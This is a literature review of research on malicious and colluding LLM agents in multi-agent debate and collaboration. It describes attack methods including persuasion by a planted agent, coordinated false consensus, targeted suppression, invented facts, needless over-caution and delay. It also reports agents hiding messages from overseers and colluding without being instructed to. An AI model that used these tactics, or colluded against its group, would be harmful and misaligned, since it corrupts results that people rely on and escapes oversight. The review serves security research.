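# Malicious coordination and manipulation of shared reasoning among LLM agents: prior work and its assumptions

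## How do language-model agents reason together, and what counts as an attack?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. It becomes an agent when a developer gives it a role and input, such as messages, and acts on its output, which may be a reply, a decision or a command to a computer. Two or more agents whose outputs affect one another make up a multi-agent system. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a "systematization of knowledge" that organizes 197 works on the security of such systems, defines them by whether the agents interact. Under this definition, ten agents running on the same model can form a multi-agent system, but a single agent that samples ten answers and keeps the most common one does not.

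Besides dividing up the work, agents in a group usually read one another's arguments, evidence, notes and unfinished conclusions, and build on them. This shared reasoning makes the group useful, but an attacker can manipulate it.

### How a debate runs

The best-studied form of shared reasoning is multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) sets out the version that most later experiments copy. Each agent first answers the same question alone, giving its reasons. It then reads the other agents' answers and reasons and revises its own reply, repeating this step for a fixed number of rounds. Finally, an aggregation rule, usually a majority vote, combines the agents' final answers into one group answer. Some studies count the initial answers as round one and others as round zero, so "three rounds" can mean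 two exchanges or three.

One of Du and colleagues' transcripts shows how the procedure is meant to work. Two agents had to find the total number of gems in a chest that holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent correctly found 140 rubies and 280 emeralds, for a total of 595 gems. The other guessed and got 225. After reading the correct working, the second agent fixed its count of rubies but also subtracted 35 from the emeralds, which gave 560. After one more exchange, it agreed on 595.

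Du and colleagues had three agents debate for two rounds, which raised accuracy on arithmetic from 67% for a single agent to 82%. A majority vote without debate reached only 69%. On grade-school maths problems, a single agent scored 77%, the vote 81% and debate 85%. In some groups, every agent started with a wrong answer and the group still reached the right one, which no vote could have achieved. Du and colleagues also described the agents as rather "agreeable" and found that prompts that made them more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

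Agents share more than arguments. One agent may look up documents and pass them on as evidence. Agents may also write summaries, plans and histories into a common memory. Yang and colleagues point out that a bad entry there can keep influencing other agents after the exchange that produced it has ended. In a few newer systems, agents exchange hidden states instead of text. These are the arrays of numbers a model computes between input and output, and a person cannot read them like a transcript.

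### Debate with no attacker present

Later experiments found much less benefit from debate. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) tested five copies of one model on seven benchmarks and compared their vote before any exchange with their vote after debate. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% correct, and a vote among five without debate averaged 76.9%. The group's average fell to 73.8% after two rounds of debate and to 70.5% after five, below the single agent. On arithmetic, where debate had beaten the vote by nearly 13 points in Du and colleagues' experiments, the group scored 99% by voting without debate and 76% after two rounds of debate.

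Choi and colleagues explain the result with a probability model in which an agent's belief is a tally of marks for each answer. An agent with three marks for the right answer and two for a wrong one gives the right answer 60% of the time, and each answer it reads adds a mark. When three such agents exchange answers, each adds on average 1.8 right marks and 1.2 wrong ones, counting its own answer, so it ends up with 4.8 right marks out of 8, which is still 60%. The percentage may rise or fall in a particular debate, but on average it stays the same, which makes it a martingale. In this model, all the improvement comes from the vote, which turns a modest individual lead for the right answer into a strong collective one.

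If one of the three agents always sends the wrong answer, the expected tally for an honest agent after a single exchange is 4.2 out of 8, or 52.5%. Updating does no harm on average when the agents are equals, but it favours an agent that never updates.

The tally model counts peers' replies and ignores the arguments in them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) presents it alongside a rival theory in which one strong correct response raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round, so debate can outperform voting. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports evidence that points the same way, since debate helped more when the agents' first proposals included more correct answers.

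Debate can make a group's answers worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B. On commonsense questions, the group's vote was less accurate after debate than before it in all ten groups. The same happened in seven groups on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, and in four on grade-school maths. The largest drop was on MMLU, from 40% to 28%, in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. Agents changed from right to wrong answers more often than from wrong to right, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Promising them a reward for correct answers did not help. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), agents that started in a correct majority ended correct more than 97% of the time. When agents started in a wrong majority, stronger models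 did better than weaker ones, which were poor judges of other agents' arguments.

The cleanest comparison is in *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026). Three copies of a model debated for three rounds, while a control group reconsidered the same questions for three rounds without seeing one another's answers. Debate improved accuracy over the opening vote by about one percentage point in two models, with no clear gain in the third. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than in the control. The paper measures the loss of independence with the formula 3/(1 + 2ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong. Three agents count as three voters if they are fully independent and as one if they are always right or wrong together. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had initially divided the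 group, three agents counted as 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 in the control groups.

Most of these experiments used small models, and today's strongest ones may weigh arguments better. Still, the direction of the results is consistent enough that an attack study needs a control in which the same group debates for just as long without an attacker. Wynn and colleagues' Llama and Mistral group lost twelve points with no adversary present, so a fall of that size after one joined would not show that the adversary had any effect.

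### Adding an attacker

In 2024, researchers began studying deliberate sabotage. In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) kept the 2023 debate procedure but gave one of the three agents a wrong answer, told it to convince the others, and reminded it after each round to hold its position. Such an agent is called malicious, meaning that it takes part as an ordinary member while pursuing a goal that conflicts with the group's. An honest agent pursues the group's task, whether or not its answers are right.

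The treasure chest example shows how such an attack can work. Suppose agents A and B are honest and both find 595, while agent C is instructed to argue for 560. In its first reply, C writes that the "35 fewer" applies to the emeralds too, so there are 245 of them. B reads this, decides it overlooked a condition, and changes its answer. A checks the wording again and keeps its answer.

| Round | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C (malicious) | Majority |
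|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: separate answers | 595 | 595 | 560 | 595 |
| 2: first exchange | 595 | 560 | 560 | 560 |
| 3: second exchange | 595 | 560 | 560 | 560 |

A vote after round one would have been safe, because C holds only one of the three votes and needed the exchange of reasons to win a second. From round two onwards, A is the only agent with the right answer, the position in which Wynn and colleagues' agents gave way most often. Amayuelas and colleagues measure how much the accuracy of the majority vote changes between the first and last rounds, and how many agents come to agree with the adversary. Other studies report an attack success rate, the share of cases in which the group ends with the outcome the attacker wanted, though they differ on what they count.

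Any such figure depends on what the attacker could do. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and controls. Yang and colleagues ask that it give the attacker's starting position, capabilities and persistence, and also name the party and the property that need protection. They distinguish four positions:

- An outsider controls content or services beyond the system. In the example, an outsider could plant a web page with a false solution for an agent to find.
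- A user works through the ordinary interface, and could word the question so as to mislead.
- A member controls one or more of the participating agents, as C's operator does.
- A controller of shared infrastructure holds a component on which all the agents rely, such as the coordinator, the message router or the memory store. This attacker could rewrite A's message before B reads it.

Attackers in the same position can have different powers. One member may only be able to send messages, while another can also write to the shared memory or bring in more agents. The extreme case is the Byzantine agent of distributed computing, which may deviate from the protocol in any way. Yang and colleagues count a drop in accuracy as a security failure only if it violates a property that somebody had set out to protect, and they want evidence that the interaction between agents caused the drop.

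Most of the studies reviewed here concern attacks by members of the group. A member does not need to break in, because the other agents already read its messages. An attacker could also realistically hold this position if agents with different owners come to work together, as Amayuelas and colleagues expect.

### Error, malice and collusion

C's message could have come from an honest agent. One of Du and colleagues' agents made the same mistake with the emeralds, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone. An honest error can also spread much as a lie does. *Position* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how other agents take one agent's hallucination, a fluent but false statement, as valid input and reinforce it in later exchanges. C differs from an honest agent in its goal. The experimenter knows that goal because they wrote it, but someone who reads only the debate may be unable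 to tell what it is.

Collusion requires at least two parties. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) gives the common definition, in which several parties depart from the rules in a coordinated way to gain an advantage at the expense of others. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller definition from *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems* (Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues). This definition has three components: a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a shared gain at a victim's expense.

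Foxabbott and colleagues define collusion by the colluders' gain and the victims' loss. They don't require secrecy, because the harm is the same whether or not the agents hide it, or intent, because they did not want to assume that software has intentions. In their formal version, one way of playing a game is collusive relative to another if every colluder scores higher under it and every victim scores lower. Rose and colleagues object that this still assumes intention, because it credits each agent with a known and consistent ranking of outcomes, which language models may not have. They instead test whether the agents communicated and then took actions that an external party, such as the system's operator, regards as harmful. Ideally they would also require that the harmful act depended on the messages, but checking that means rerunning events with a message removed, which is often impossible.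 Without the check, it is harder to tell collusion from two honest agents persuading each other to take the same harmful action.

Dropping intention is reasonable because intent can be hard to attribute to software. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that a simple trading algorithm may have nothing that could be called an intent to collude. It also casts doubt on whether the distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, will apply to agents that can signal in ways unlike ours. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), a legal paper, raises the same doubt about intent for AI agents in general.

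The reasons that language models write out may not solve the problem, because they can come after the decision. Batra and colleagues interrupted debating agents before they had written any reasoning. In one model, 65% of the answer changes that followed were already settled at that point, compared with 22% for agents that changed their answers without reading anything from their peers.

Agents may also coordinate without intending to. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) discusses experiments in which agents hid messages to one another inside other communication, even though nobody had explicitly rewarded them for it and, in some settings, their instructions forbade it. The suggested cause is optimisation towards a badly specified objective that secret messages happen to serve. Without intention, collusion can be defined as coordination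 between two or more agents that serves them, or a hidden goal, at the expense of the group's task or rules. An outside observer can look for this. *Colosseum* (2026), an auditing framework, scores collusion partly by regret, the amount by which a result falls short of the best one available.

### Instructed, trained or unprompted

Because intention is so hard to establish, it is more useful to ask how the bad behaviour got into an experiment. Often the experimenter writes an explicit attack objective into an agent's instructions. This creates a prompted attacker, like the one used by Amayuelas and colleagues, and leaves the model's parameters (the numbers that training sets) unchanged. For a trained attacker, the experimenter also changes the parameters to make the model better at the attack. In studies of unprompted collusion, the instructions contain no harmful goal, and the agents' behaviour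 comes from the incentives they face, such as profit or a score.

These set-ups support different conclusions. Experiments with prompted attackers measure the damage an attacker does once planted in a group, but they cannot measure how often agents turn against a group of their own accord. Trained attackers represent an adversary with more skill and resources. Only the unprompted studies provide evidence about spontaneous misconduct, and even there the experimenter arranges the temptation. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026) offered agents built on twelve models tools for colluding in strategic games. Some agents accepted the tools even while acknowledging that they were unfair. The wording of the offer also mattered, since an agent that refuses a tool described as unfair may accept the same tool without that description.

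Findings from one kind of study may not carry over to another. Rose and colleagues built detectors from the internal activity of agents that were instructed to collude. The detectors worked well on new tasks where agents were also instructed to collude, but only partly on agents that had begun to collude without being told to.

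## How much harm can one malicious agent do by argument?

The first measurements come from a 2024 experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, in which one of three agents defended a wrong answer that the experimenters had chosen. All three agents ran on the same model and debated for three rounds, which allowed two exchanges. The experimenters drew 100 questions from each of four sets: MMLU, medical entrance exams (MedMCQA), legal questions from Supreme Court cases (Scalr), and TruthfulQA, which collects questions people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. They ran everything five times.

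They measure the change from the first round to the last in the accuracy of the majority vote and in agreement, which is the share of the other agents that give the adversary's answer. In one transcript, the question is why programs written in C are prone to buffer overflows, a kind of memory error. Both honest agents start with the right option. One switches to the adversary's option after the first exchange and the other after the second, so agreement goes from none to half to all, and the majority vote goes from right to wrong.

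With OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the vote fell by 20 to 30 percentage points on every question set, and agreement with the adversary rose by 28 to 40 points. With three small open models, the vote fell by about 9 to 25 points. With the newer GPT-4o, the change in the vote ranged from a 6-point loss to a 9-point gain, and agreement with the adversary fell on all four sets.

| Correct answers, first round → last round (%) | GPT-3.5: group vote | GPT-3.5: honest agents | GPT-4o: group vote | GPT-4o: honest agents |
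|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.2 → 21.6 | 55.5 → 28.3 | 57.4 → 60.0 | 66.6 → 65.3 |
| MMLU | 55.6 → 26.0 | 61.6 → 33.5 | 81.0 → 75.0 | 85.0 → 83.5 |
| MedMCQA | 43.2 → 23.2 | 53.6 → 30.6 | 70.5 → 64.9 | 75.7 → 68.9 |
| Scalr | 43.6 → 21.4 | 53.3 → 32.3 | 58.1 → 66.9 | 70.0 → 74.9 |

GPT-4o looks much harder to persuade, but it also followed its instructions less reliably as an attacker. On MMLU, the GPT-4o adversary gave the right answer to 33% of the questions in the first round and 16% in the last, although it had been assigned wrong answers. As it switched to those wrong answers, it would agree less with the honest agents, who were mostly right, and the group lost some correct votes. This probably explains why the accuracy of the group's vote fell by 6 points while the honest agents' own accuracy fell by only 1.5.

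In their introduction, Amayuelas and colleagues report much larger losses, from 10% to almost 40%. Those figures compare the attacked group's final vote with that of a group of three honest agents. The changes in the table compare the attacked group's final vote with its own first-round vote. The group is already at a disadvantage in that round, before any agent has read another's answer, because one of its three votes is usually wrong.

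### A bad vote and a changed mind

That initial disadvantage can be calculated by assuming that each honest agent is right with probability p, independently of the others. A majority of three is then right with probability 3p² − 2p³. If an agent that is always wrong replaces one of them, both of the others have to be right, which has probability p². For p = 0.8, Amayuelas and colleagues calculate that accuracy falls from 89.6% to 64%, a loss of 25.6 percentage points without any argument. In general, the loss is 2p²(1 − p), which is at most 29.6 points.

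Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so an adversary's vote usually lowers accuracy less than it would if their errors were independent. If the two honest agents were always right or wrong together, they would outvote the adversary whenever they were right, and its vote would not lower accuracy.

A malicious agent can hurt a group in two ways. It casts a bad vote where an honest agent could have cast a good one, and it may also persuade honest agents to change their minds. A fall in the group's accuracy combines both effects. The difference matters because a better voting rule could deal with a bad vote but would help little once most of the honest agents believe the wrong answer.

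One way to separate an attacker's persuasion from its vote is to leave the attacker out of the count. *Persuasion from Within* (2026), which studies attackers improved by training, takes the majority over the honest agents alone, so the attacker can win only by persuading them. *MADBench* (2026), a security benchmark for debate, instead tracks how many honest agents switch from a right answer to a wrong one. In a test where three of five agents gave the same wrong answer, the attack succeeded in 28.3% of cases, but at most 3.26% of the honest agents who had been right switched, so nearly all of the damage came from the attackers' votes.

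Counting only honest agents isn't quite enough, because agents also change their answers for reasons other than a malicious agent's arguments. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) measured how often models changed an answer on reflection. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the rate ranged from 11.91% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. Honest peers also mislead one another. In debates among honest copies of the small model Qwen3-4B, *SLMJury* (2026) found that when the agents initially disagreed, wrong arguments swayed the agent with the right answer in 35–40% of cases.

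The effect of speaking order can also be mistaken for persuasiveness. In Du and colleagues' procedure, all agents reply at once, but in some systems they take turns. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave one honest agent false information and varied when it spoke. The other agents adopted its answer in at most 17% of cases when it spoke first, and in 24% to 62% when it spoke last.

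The best test of persuasion therefore measures only the honest agents and compares them with their counterparts in a matching group where an honest agent replaces the attacker. By this standard, the GPT-3.5 results are good but incomplete evidence. The honest agents' accuracy fell by 21 to 28 points, which the adversary's vote cannot explain, and they moved towards the adversary's answer. But the round-by-round figures have no all-honest group for comparison, so some of the decline may be the accuracy that weak models ordinarily lose in debate.

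Amayuelas and colleagues also tried to make the adversary more convincing by having a model choose the best of several drafts of each argument. On TruthfulQA, the GPT-3.5 group's loss grew from 26 to 32 points, but agreement with the adversary rose by 30 points instead of 40. The stronger arguments apparently did more to confuse the honest agents than to persuade them of the adversary's answer. Letting the debate run for up to nine rounds didn't help the group recover, because agents that had switched to the wrong answer kept it.

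### Replacing an honest agent with a malicious one

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026) include the matching group in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*. They start with three agents running on the same model, then replace one with an agent on a different model. In one version the new agent is honest, and in the other it is instructed to defend a wrong answer. All groups debate for five rounds, and the results below exclude the new agent's own answers.

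| Final accuracy of the remaining honest agents (%) | No newcomer | Honest newcomer | Malicious newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, hard competition maths | 41.8 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4.1, hard competition maths | 74.8 | 81.4 | 74.5 |
| Llama 1B, grade-school maths | 40.1 | 43.7 | 33.2 |

The group of Llama-3.1-70B agents scored 49 points lower with a malicious newcomer than with an honest one. The newcomer's vote is excluded, so the whole difference comes from how the Llama agents responded to what it wrote. About 29 of those points are the gain an honest newcomer would have brought, and the other 20 are a drop from the group's score with no newcomer. GPT-4.1 lost almost nothing to the malicious newcomer, but an honest one would have added 7 points.

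Nilayam and colleagues give more weight to the share of answer changes that end in a wrong answer, including changes from one wrong answer to another, than to these accuracy figures. For the Llama-3.1-70B agents, this share was 89% with no newcomer, 35% with an honest one and 90% with a malicious one. They conclude that almost all of the attacker's harm comes from losing the benefit an honest peer would have brought, and that the attacker adds less than one percentage point of harm of its own.

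That conclusion depends too much on the measure. The Llama agents changed their answers in 12% of cases on their own and in 44% with the malicious newcomer. The share of changes that were harmful stayed the same, so harmful changes rose from 11% to 40% of all opportunities to revise, and the agents' final accuracy fell by roughly half.

The choice of measure also affects the paper's practical advice. An operator who doesn't know whether an outside agent is honest still gains, on average, by adding it if the chance that it is malicious is below b/(b + c), where b is the benefit of an honest agent and c is the harm from a malicious one. Using the share of harmful changes, Nilayam and colleagues get thresholds of 98%, 88% and 77% for the three rows of the table, so adding almost any outside agent would be worthwhile. With final accuracies, the same formula gives about 59%, 96% and 34%. For the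 small Llama agents, adding a newcomer would then be worthwhile only if the odds that it was honest were at least roughly two to one. Nilayam and colleagues say that the threshold should be lower for anyone who minds new errors more than missed corrections.

They also tested groups that already contained an attacker running on the same model as its victims. They measured how often at least one honest agent ended up wrong on questions that all the honest agents had first answered correctly. With Llama-3.1-70B, this rate was 13.6% in a clean group and 30.8% in an attacked one. It fell to 6.1% when an honest agent running on gpt-oss-120b replaced one of the attacked group's two honest Llama agents. On SciBench, a set of science problems, the corresponding figures for GPT-4.1 were 0.4%, 7.3% and 2.6%. Diversity seems to make a group more resilient, but the replacement is counted among the honest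 agents, so part of the improvement may be because gpt-oss-120b is harder to persuade.

With GPT-4.1 on competition maths, the attacker had hardly any overall effect. In the attacked group, 9.1% of initially correct questions went wrong, compared with 8.7% in the clean group. However, in 78 cases an honest agent finished right in the clean group and wrong in the attacked one, and in another 78 cases the reverse happened. On some questions the attacker kept the others on a wrong answer, and on others its presence stopped an agent from abandoning a right one.

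In the same setting, Nilayam and colleagues tested whether the quality of the argument matters. The attacker gave a bare wrong answer, a confident assertion, a short rationale or an elaborate made-up derivation, on 100 questions each. The share of initially correct questions that went wrong was 7.5%, 5.4%, 5.8% and 10.0% respectively, with no clear trend. They suggest that a committed wrong peer does the harm, whatever it argues. But all four figures are close to the 8.7% measured with no attacker, so the attacker had little effect with any of the arguments. A test on the Llama agents, which were easy to mislead, would have been more informative. Nilayam and colleagues also acknowledge that wrong answers in mathematics are easy to check. A clever argument may matter more where wrong answers are harder to check.

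### Persuading a single decision-maker

In some systems, an agent hears from others and decides alone, without a vote, so an attacker can only do harm through what it tells that agent. Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had one agent explain the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms while a second argued forcefully for a false one. A third agent, running on the same model, read both arguments once and picked a winner. One question was whether sharks can get cancer. They can, but the second agent insisted that a unique immune system protects them.

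Agarwal and Khanna count how often the judge picks the falsehood, then weight each decision by the judge's confidence. If a judge is wrong on two questions out of ten, the plain rate is 20%. If its confidence is 0.9 on those two and 0.6 on the other eight, the weighted rate rises to 1.8/6.6, or 27%, because the judge is more confident when it is wrong. Confidence combines the judge's own rating, from 1 to 5, with the probability the model assigns to its choice.

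The experiments used five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and even the smaller ones could persuade a judge to accept a false answer, often with high confidence. Judges did best when the arguments were about 90 to 120 words long. Shorter arguments may leave out the facts needed to tell the answers apart, and longer ones leave more room for rhetoric. Most of the models were misled more on ordinary questions than on those classified as adversarial in TruthfulQA.

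This design rules out the effect of a bad vote, but it has two other problems. Only the liar was allowed to be persuasive, so the experiment partly compares two styles of writing. The judge also never answered the question before reading the arguments. TruthfulQA contains many falsehoods that language models already tend to repeat, so the judge might have made some of its errors anyway.

*Adversarial robustness of LLM-based multi-agent systems for engineering problems* tests a second design without a vote, one closer to a workplace. A team leader discusses a problem with an advisor who gives misleading advice, then accepts or rejects the wrong solution. The outcome depended heavily on the leader's instructions, which in the standard version included a warning about the advisor. It also depended on the task, the number and order of the agents, and even their names. A success rate from one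 experiment is therefore a poor guide to the next.

*Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, hold on to their initial beliefs much more firmly than other models. They also become much more persuasive when other agents can read that chain of thought. Switching all of a group's agents to reasoning models may therefore make the honest agents harder to mislead but also make a malicious one more persuasive.

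### Four kinds of concealed disruption

An attacker in a debate has to defend a wrong answer in the open. In a team that writes code or solves a problem in stages, it can do damage without stating anything so easy to check. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Mole?*, instructed one agent to disrupt the work while appearing cooperative, in one of four ways:

- **Shifting the problem.** The agent steers the discussion to a related task that nobody asked for, and the group ends up solving that one.
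- **Over-caution.** It argues for a worse solution on the grounds that it is safer or simpler. In one example, the team fills its code with needless error handling.
- **Invented background facts.** It presents something false as common knowledge, such as a software library that does not exist.
- **Delay.** It raises side issues and asks for more checks, without pushing the group towards a wrong answer.

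All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini. They worked in three arrangements on six kinds of task, including exam questions, arithmetic, short biographies and programming. In the first arrangement, they discussed as equals and voted. In the second, a coordinator handed out the work. In the third, the work passed down through layers, from an analyst to specialists to a checker. The table averages the changes over the six tasks.

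| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Equals who vote | Coordinator | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting the problem | −11.7 | −7.2 | −11.3 |
| Over-caution | −8.7 | −9.0 | −8.7 |
| Invented background facts | −18.8 | −9.3 | −12.2 |
| Delay | −1.3 | +0.3 | −1.2 |

Invented facts did the most damage, especially in groups of equals, where no agent was assigned to check them. In those groups, accuracy fell from 84% to 55% on the programming task and from 70% to 45% on biographies. Shifting the problem hurt programming even more, lowering accuracy to 51%, presumably because code that solves the wrong task scores nothing. Over-caution did most of its harm on exam questions. Each result is based on 100 questions, so a difference of a few points on a single task could be due to chance.

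Delay left accuracy almost unchanged, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed its effect. It made the groups use more tokens, the small units of text by which providers charge for the use of a model. Token use rose by 56% when the agents worked as equals, 25% when they had a coordinator and 49% when they worked in layers.

Xie and colleagues measured the accuracy of the whole group, so their results cannot show how much of the loss in accuracy came from persuasion. An agent that spends its turns on the wrong task also fails to do its share of the right one. The results for groups with a coordinator are especially hard to interpret because the researchers placed the malicious agent at random. A malicious coordinator could misdirect every other agent, while a malicious agent in another position might only spoil its own part.

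Another result does suggest that the influence spreads through the conversation. With problem-shifting on the programming task, accuracy among equals fell from 56% with three agents to 31% with six, even though one bad vote should matter less in a larger group. Amayuelas and colleagues found the opposite on TruthfulQA, where final answers improved with more agents. The attack may explain the difference, since each additional agent can elaborate on the wrong task. Another possible explanation is that larger groups write worse code even when all their members are honest.

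### Malicious models in systems that do not debate

Models can also work together without exchanging arguments. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to five honest ones, each a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained for a different field. They made malicious models in four ways. The simplest was to give the model a harmful instruction. The second, activation steering, adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, pushing it towards malicious behaviour. The third was further training on wrong and unsafe answers, and the fourth was reinforcement learning with the reward reversed, so that bad answers scored best.

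They tested these models in four types of system, with two versions of each. In routing, a program sends each question to one model, whose answer is final. In text-based collaboration, the models debate or give one another feedback. The third type combines the models' predictions for each next word, and the fourth merges their parameters into a single model. The last two types used only the malicious models made by training.

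Scores fell by an average of 7.12% on reasoning and 7.94% on safety. These are relative changes, averaged over every combination of system and malicious model, including many in which the score rose. The safety average combines a 22% fall on CocoNot, which tests whether a model declines requests it should decline, and a rise of about 6% on SafetyBench, the other safety test.

Routing had the largest losses, averaging 13.8% and reaching 35% in the worst case. The router sends some questions to the malicious model, whose answers go straight to the user, so no persuasion is involved. Debate lost much less, 4.79% in its worst case. Averaging the models' predictions, or merging only the models that improve the result, caused no loss on average, because the malicious model had too little weight or was left out.

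Models prompted to be malicious were fairly weak attackers, reducing performance by 3.24% in routing and 3.65% in text-based systems. Yang, Ding and colleagues take this as a reason to study trained and steered attackers instead. The routing results support this choice, because steering and inverted rewards produced much larger losses there. The debate results are more mixed. On grade-school maths, three of the four malicious models raised the debating group's score, and only the prompted one lowered it. In a repeat of this test with five honest models from different families, the prompted and steered attackers reduced the debate score from 73.7% to 67.3% and 54.1% respectively, while the two trained attackers raised it to 77.9% and 78.9%.

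A likely reason is that the training taught the models to give bad answers but did not reward them for persuading other agents, which an attacker in a debate needs to do. Bad answers alone are enough when a router passes them on.

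## What do attackers gain by working together?

Two malicious agents can do more harm than one simply because they cast two bad votes. They may do more harm if they back the same wrong answer, and still more if they coordinate what they write, for example by endorsing each other's arguments. Most experiments on collusion change several of these factors at once, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm comes from coordination.

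### How a shared target changes the vote

Suppose five agents answer the treasure chest question, whose correct answer is 595. Three are honest and initially answer correctly, two are malicious, and the most common final answer becomes the group's answer.

| Attackers argue for | Honest agents converted | Votes for 595 | Votes for 560 | Votes for 225 | Group answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 560 and 560 | none | 3 | 2 | 0 | 595 |
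| 560 and 560 | one, to 560 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 560 |
| 560 and 225 | none | 3 | 1 | 1 | 595 |
| 560 and 225 | one, to 560 | 2 | 2 | 1 | tie |
| 560 and 225 | two, to 560 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 560 |

Two attackers who back the same answer need to convert only one of the three honest agents to win the vote. If they back different answers, converting one agent produces a tie, and they need to convert two to win. Confusing an honest agent can also help attackers who agree. If one honest agent switches from 595 to a number no one else chose, attackers who agree on 560 get a 2–2 tie, while attackers who disagree still lose, with one vote each against two.

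Attackers gain from backing the same wrong answer even before anyone argues, because honest agents sometimes make mistakes. Suppose five honest agents vote on a question with four options, and a random draw settles ties. Each agent is right 80% of the time, errs independently of the others and is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options. The group then gets the right answer 97.1% of the time. Replacing two of the agents with attackers who back different wrong options lowers this by about 20 percentage points, to 76.8%. If the attackers back the same wrong option, it falls by about another 13 points, to 64.0%. The attackers don't need to exchange messages to do this, because whoever controls them can give both the same answer in advance.

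Both effects are smaller when the honest agents share a model and so tend to make the same mistakes. In either case, an experiment can isolate the effect of coordinated messages only if it compares coordinated attackers with an equal number of uncoordinated attackers that back the same wrong answer.

*MADBench* directly tests whether attackers gain from sharing a target. In a group of five GPT-4o agents, three attackers that all backed the same wrong answer succeeded on 28.3% of the questions that the group answered correctly without an attack. The success rate was 11.3% when each attacker chose its own wrong answer, and 5.7% when each attacker sent different answers to different agents. Three attackers out of five would always win a majority vote, but in this test another model, called the orchestrator, read the final replies and chose the group's answer, and it still got most questions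 right.

On one question, both honest agents began with the correct answer, *Avatar*. After reading three attackers who all named *Endgame*, one honest agent changed its answer to "inconclusive" and the other to "ambiguous", and the orchestrator chose *Endgame*. When each attacker chose its own answer, they started with *Titanic*, *Avatar 2* and, in one case, *Avatar*. The honest agents kept *Avatar*, and the orchestrator chose it.

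These percentages are consistent with only 15, 6 and 3 questions out of about 53. A single attacker has nobody to collude with, so the "colluding" and "independent" versions should do equally well, yet they succeeded in 14.8% and 7.5% of cases. Either chance or a difference in the instructions produced that 7.3-point gap. The gap with two attackers was smaller, at 5.7 points, so only the 17-point gap with three attackers is good evidence that a shared target helped.

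Newer models resisted much better. Three colluding attackers succeeded in 6.9% of cases when all the agents and the orchestrator ran on GPT-5, and in 3.3% when they ran on GPT-6 Astra.

### Endorsing, discrediting and excluding

In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make attackers collude the way people do. They placed two attackers in a group of five, which worked on each task for up to three rounds. The attackers could see only the public conversation, but their instructions named their accomplices and gave them a common wrong answer. The attackers followed one of three patterns taken from sociology.

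In false consensus, the attackers endorse each other's views and question anyone who disagrees, so that the others feel alone. In targeted suppression, they repeatedly attack one honest agent's credibility, whether or not it is right. In group exclusion, they support each other and reject everything the other members propose. One of the paper's examples shows why endorsement might work. Two attackers want the group to delete a necessary check from a program. An honest agent refutes both when they make unrelated arguments, but when they endorse each other, another agent takes their agreement as a sign that they are right.

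The two comparison attacks also used two malicious agents, but these acted independently. They confidently stated false facts in one attack and had disruptive personalities in the other. All the groups answered 100 questions from each of five sets: MMLU, three of maths problems and one of programming tasks. The table shows the average share of questions on which the attackers misled the group.

| Average attack success (%) | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
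|---|---|---|---|
| Individual: false facts | 31.6 | 32.4 | 47.4 |
| Individual: disruptive personality | 28.0 | 32.8 | 26.8 |
| Collusion: false consensus | 46.4 | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| Collusion: targeted suppression | 42.8 | 50.6 | 47.8 |
| Collusion: group exclusion | 43.8 | 43.8 | 54.4 |

Tao and colleagues report that collusion usually gives attackers an advantage of 5 to 15 percentage points. Compared with the better individual attack on each model, the advantage ranges from 0.4 points (targeted suppression on Qwen3-235B) to 19.2 points (false consensus on Qwen3-32B). The advantage varies even more on single question sets. With Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, targeted suppression succeeded on 55% of questions, while the individual attacks succeeded on 18% and 19%. With DeepSeek-V3.1 on MMLU, independent agents stating false facts misled the group on 49% of questions,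 more than targeted suppression (38%) or group exclusion (40%).

Coordination may not explain the whole advantage. The colluding attackers had a common wrong answer to promote, but Tao and colleagues describe no such target for the individual attackers. An agent with a disruptive personality may not be promoting any answer at all. Some of the gain could therefore come from the shared target, and some from instructions that explained in detail how to influence a group.

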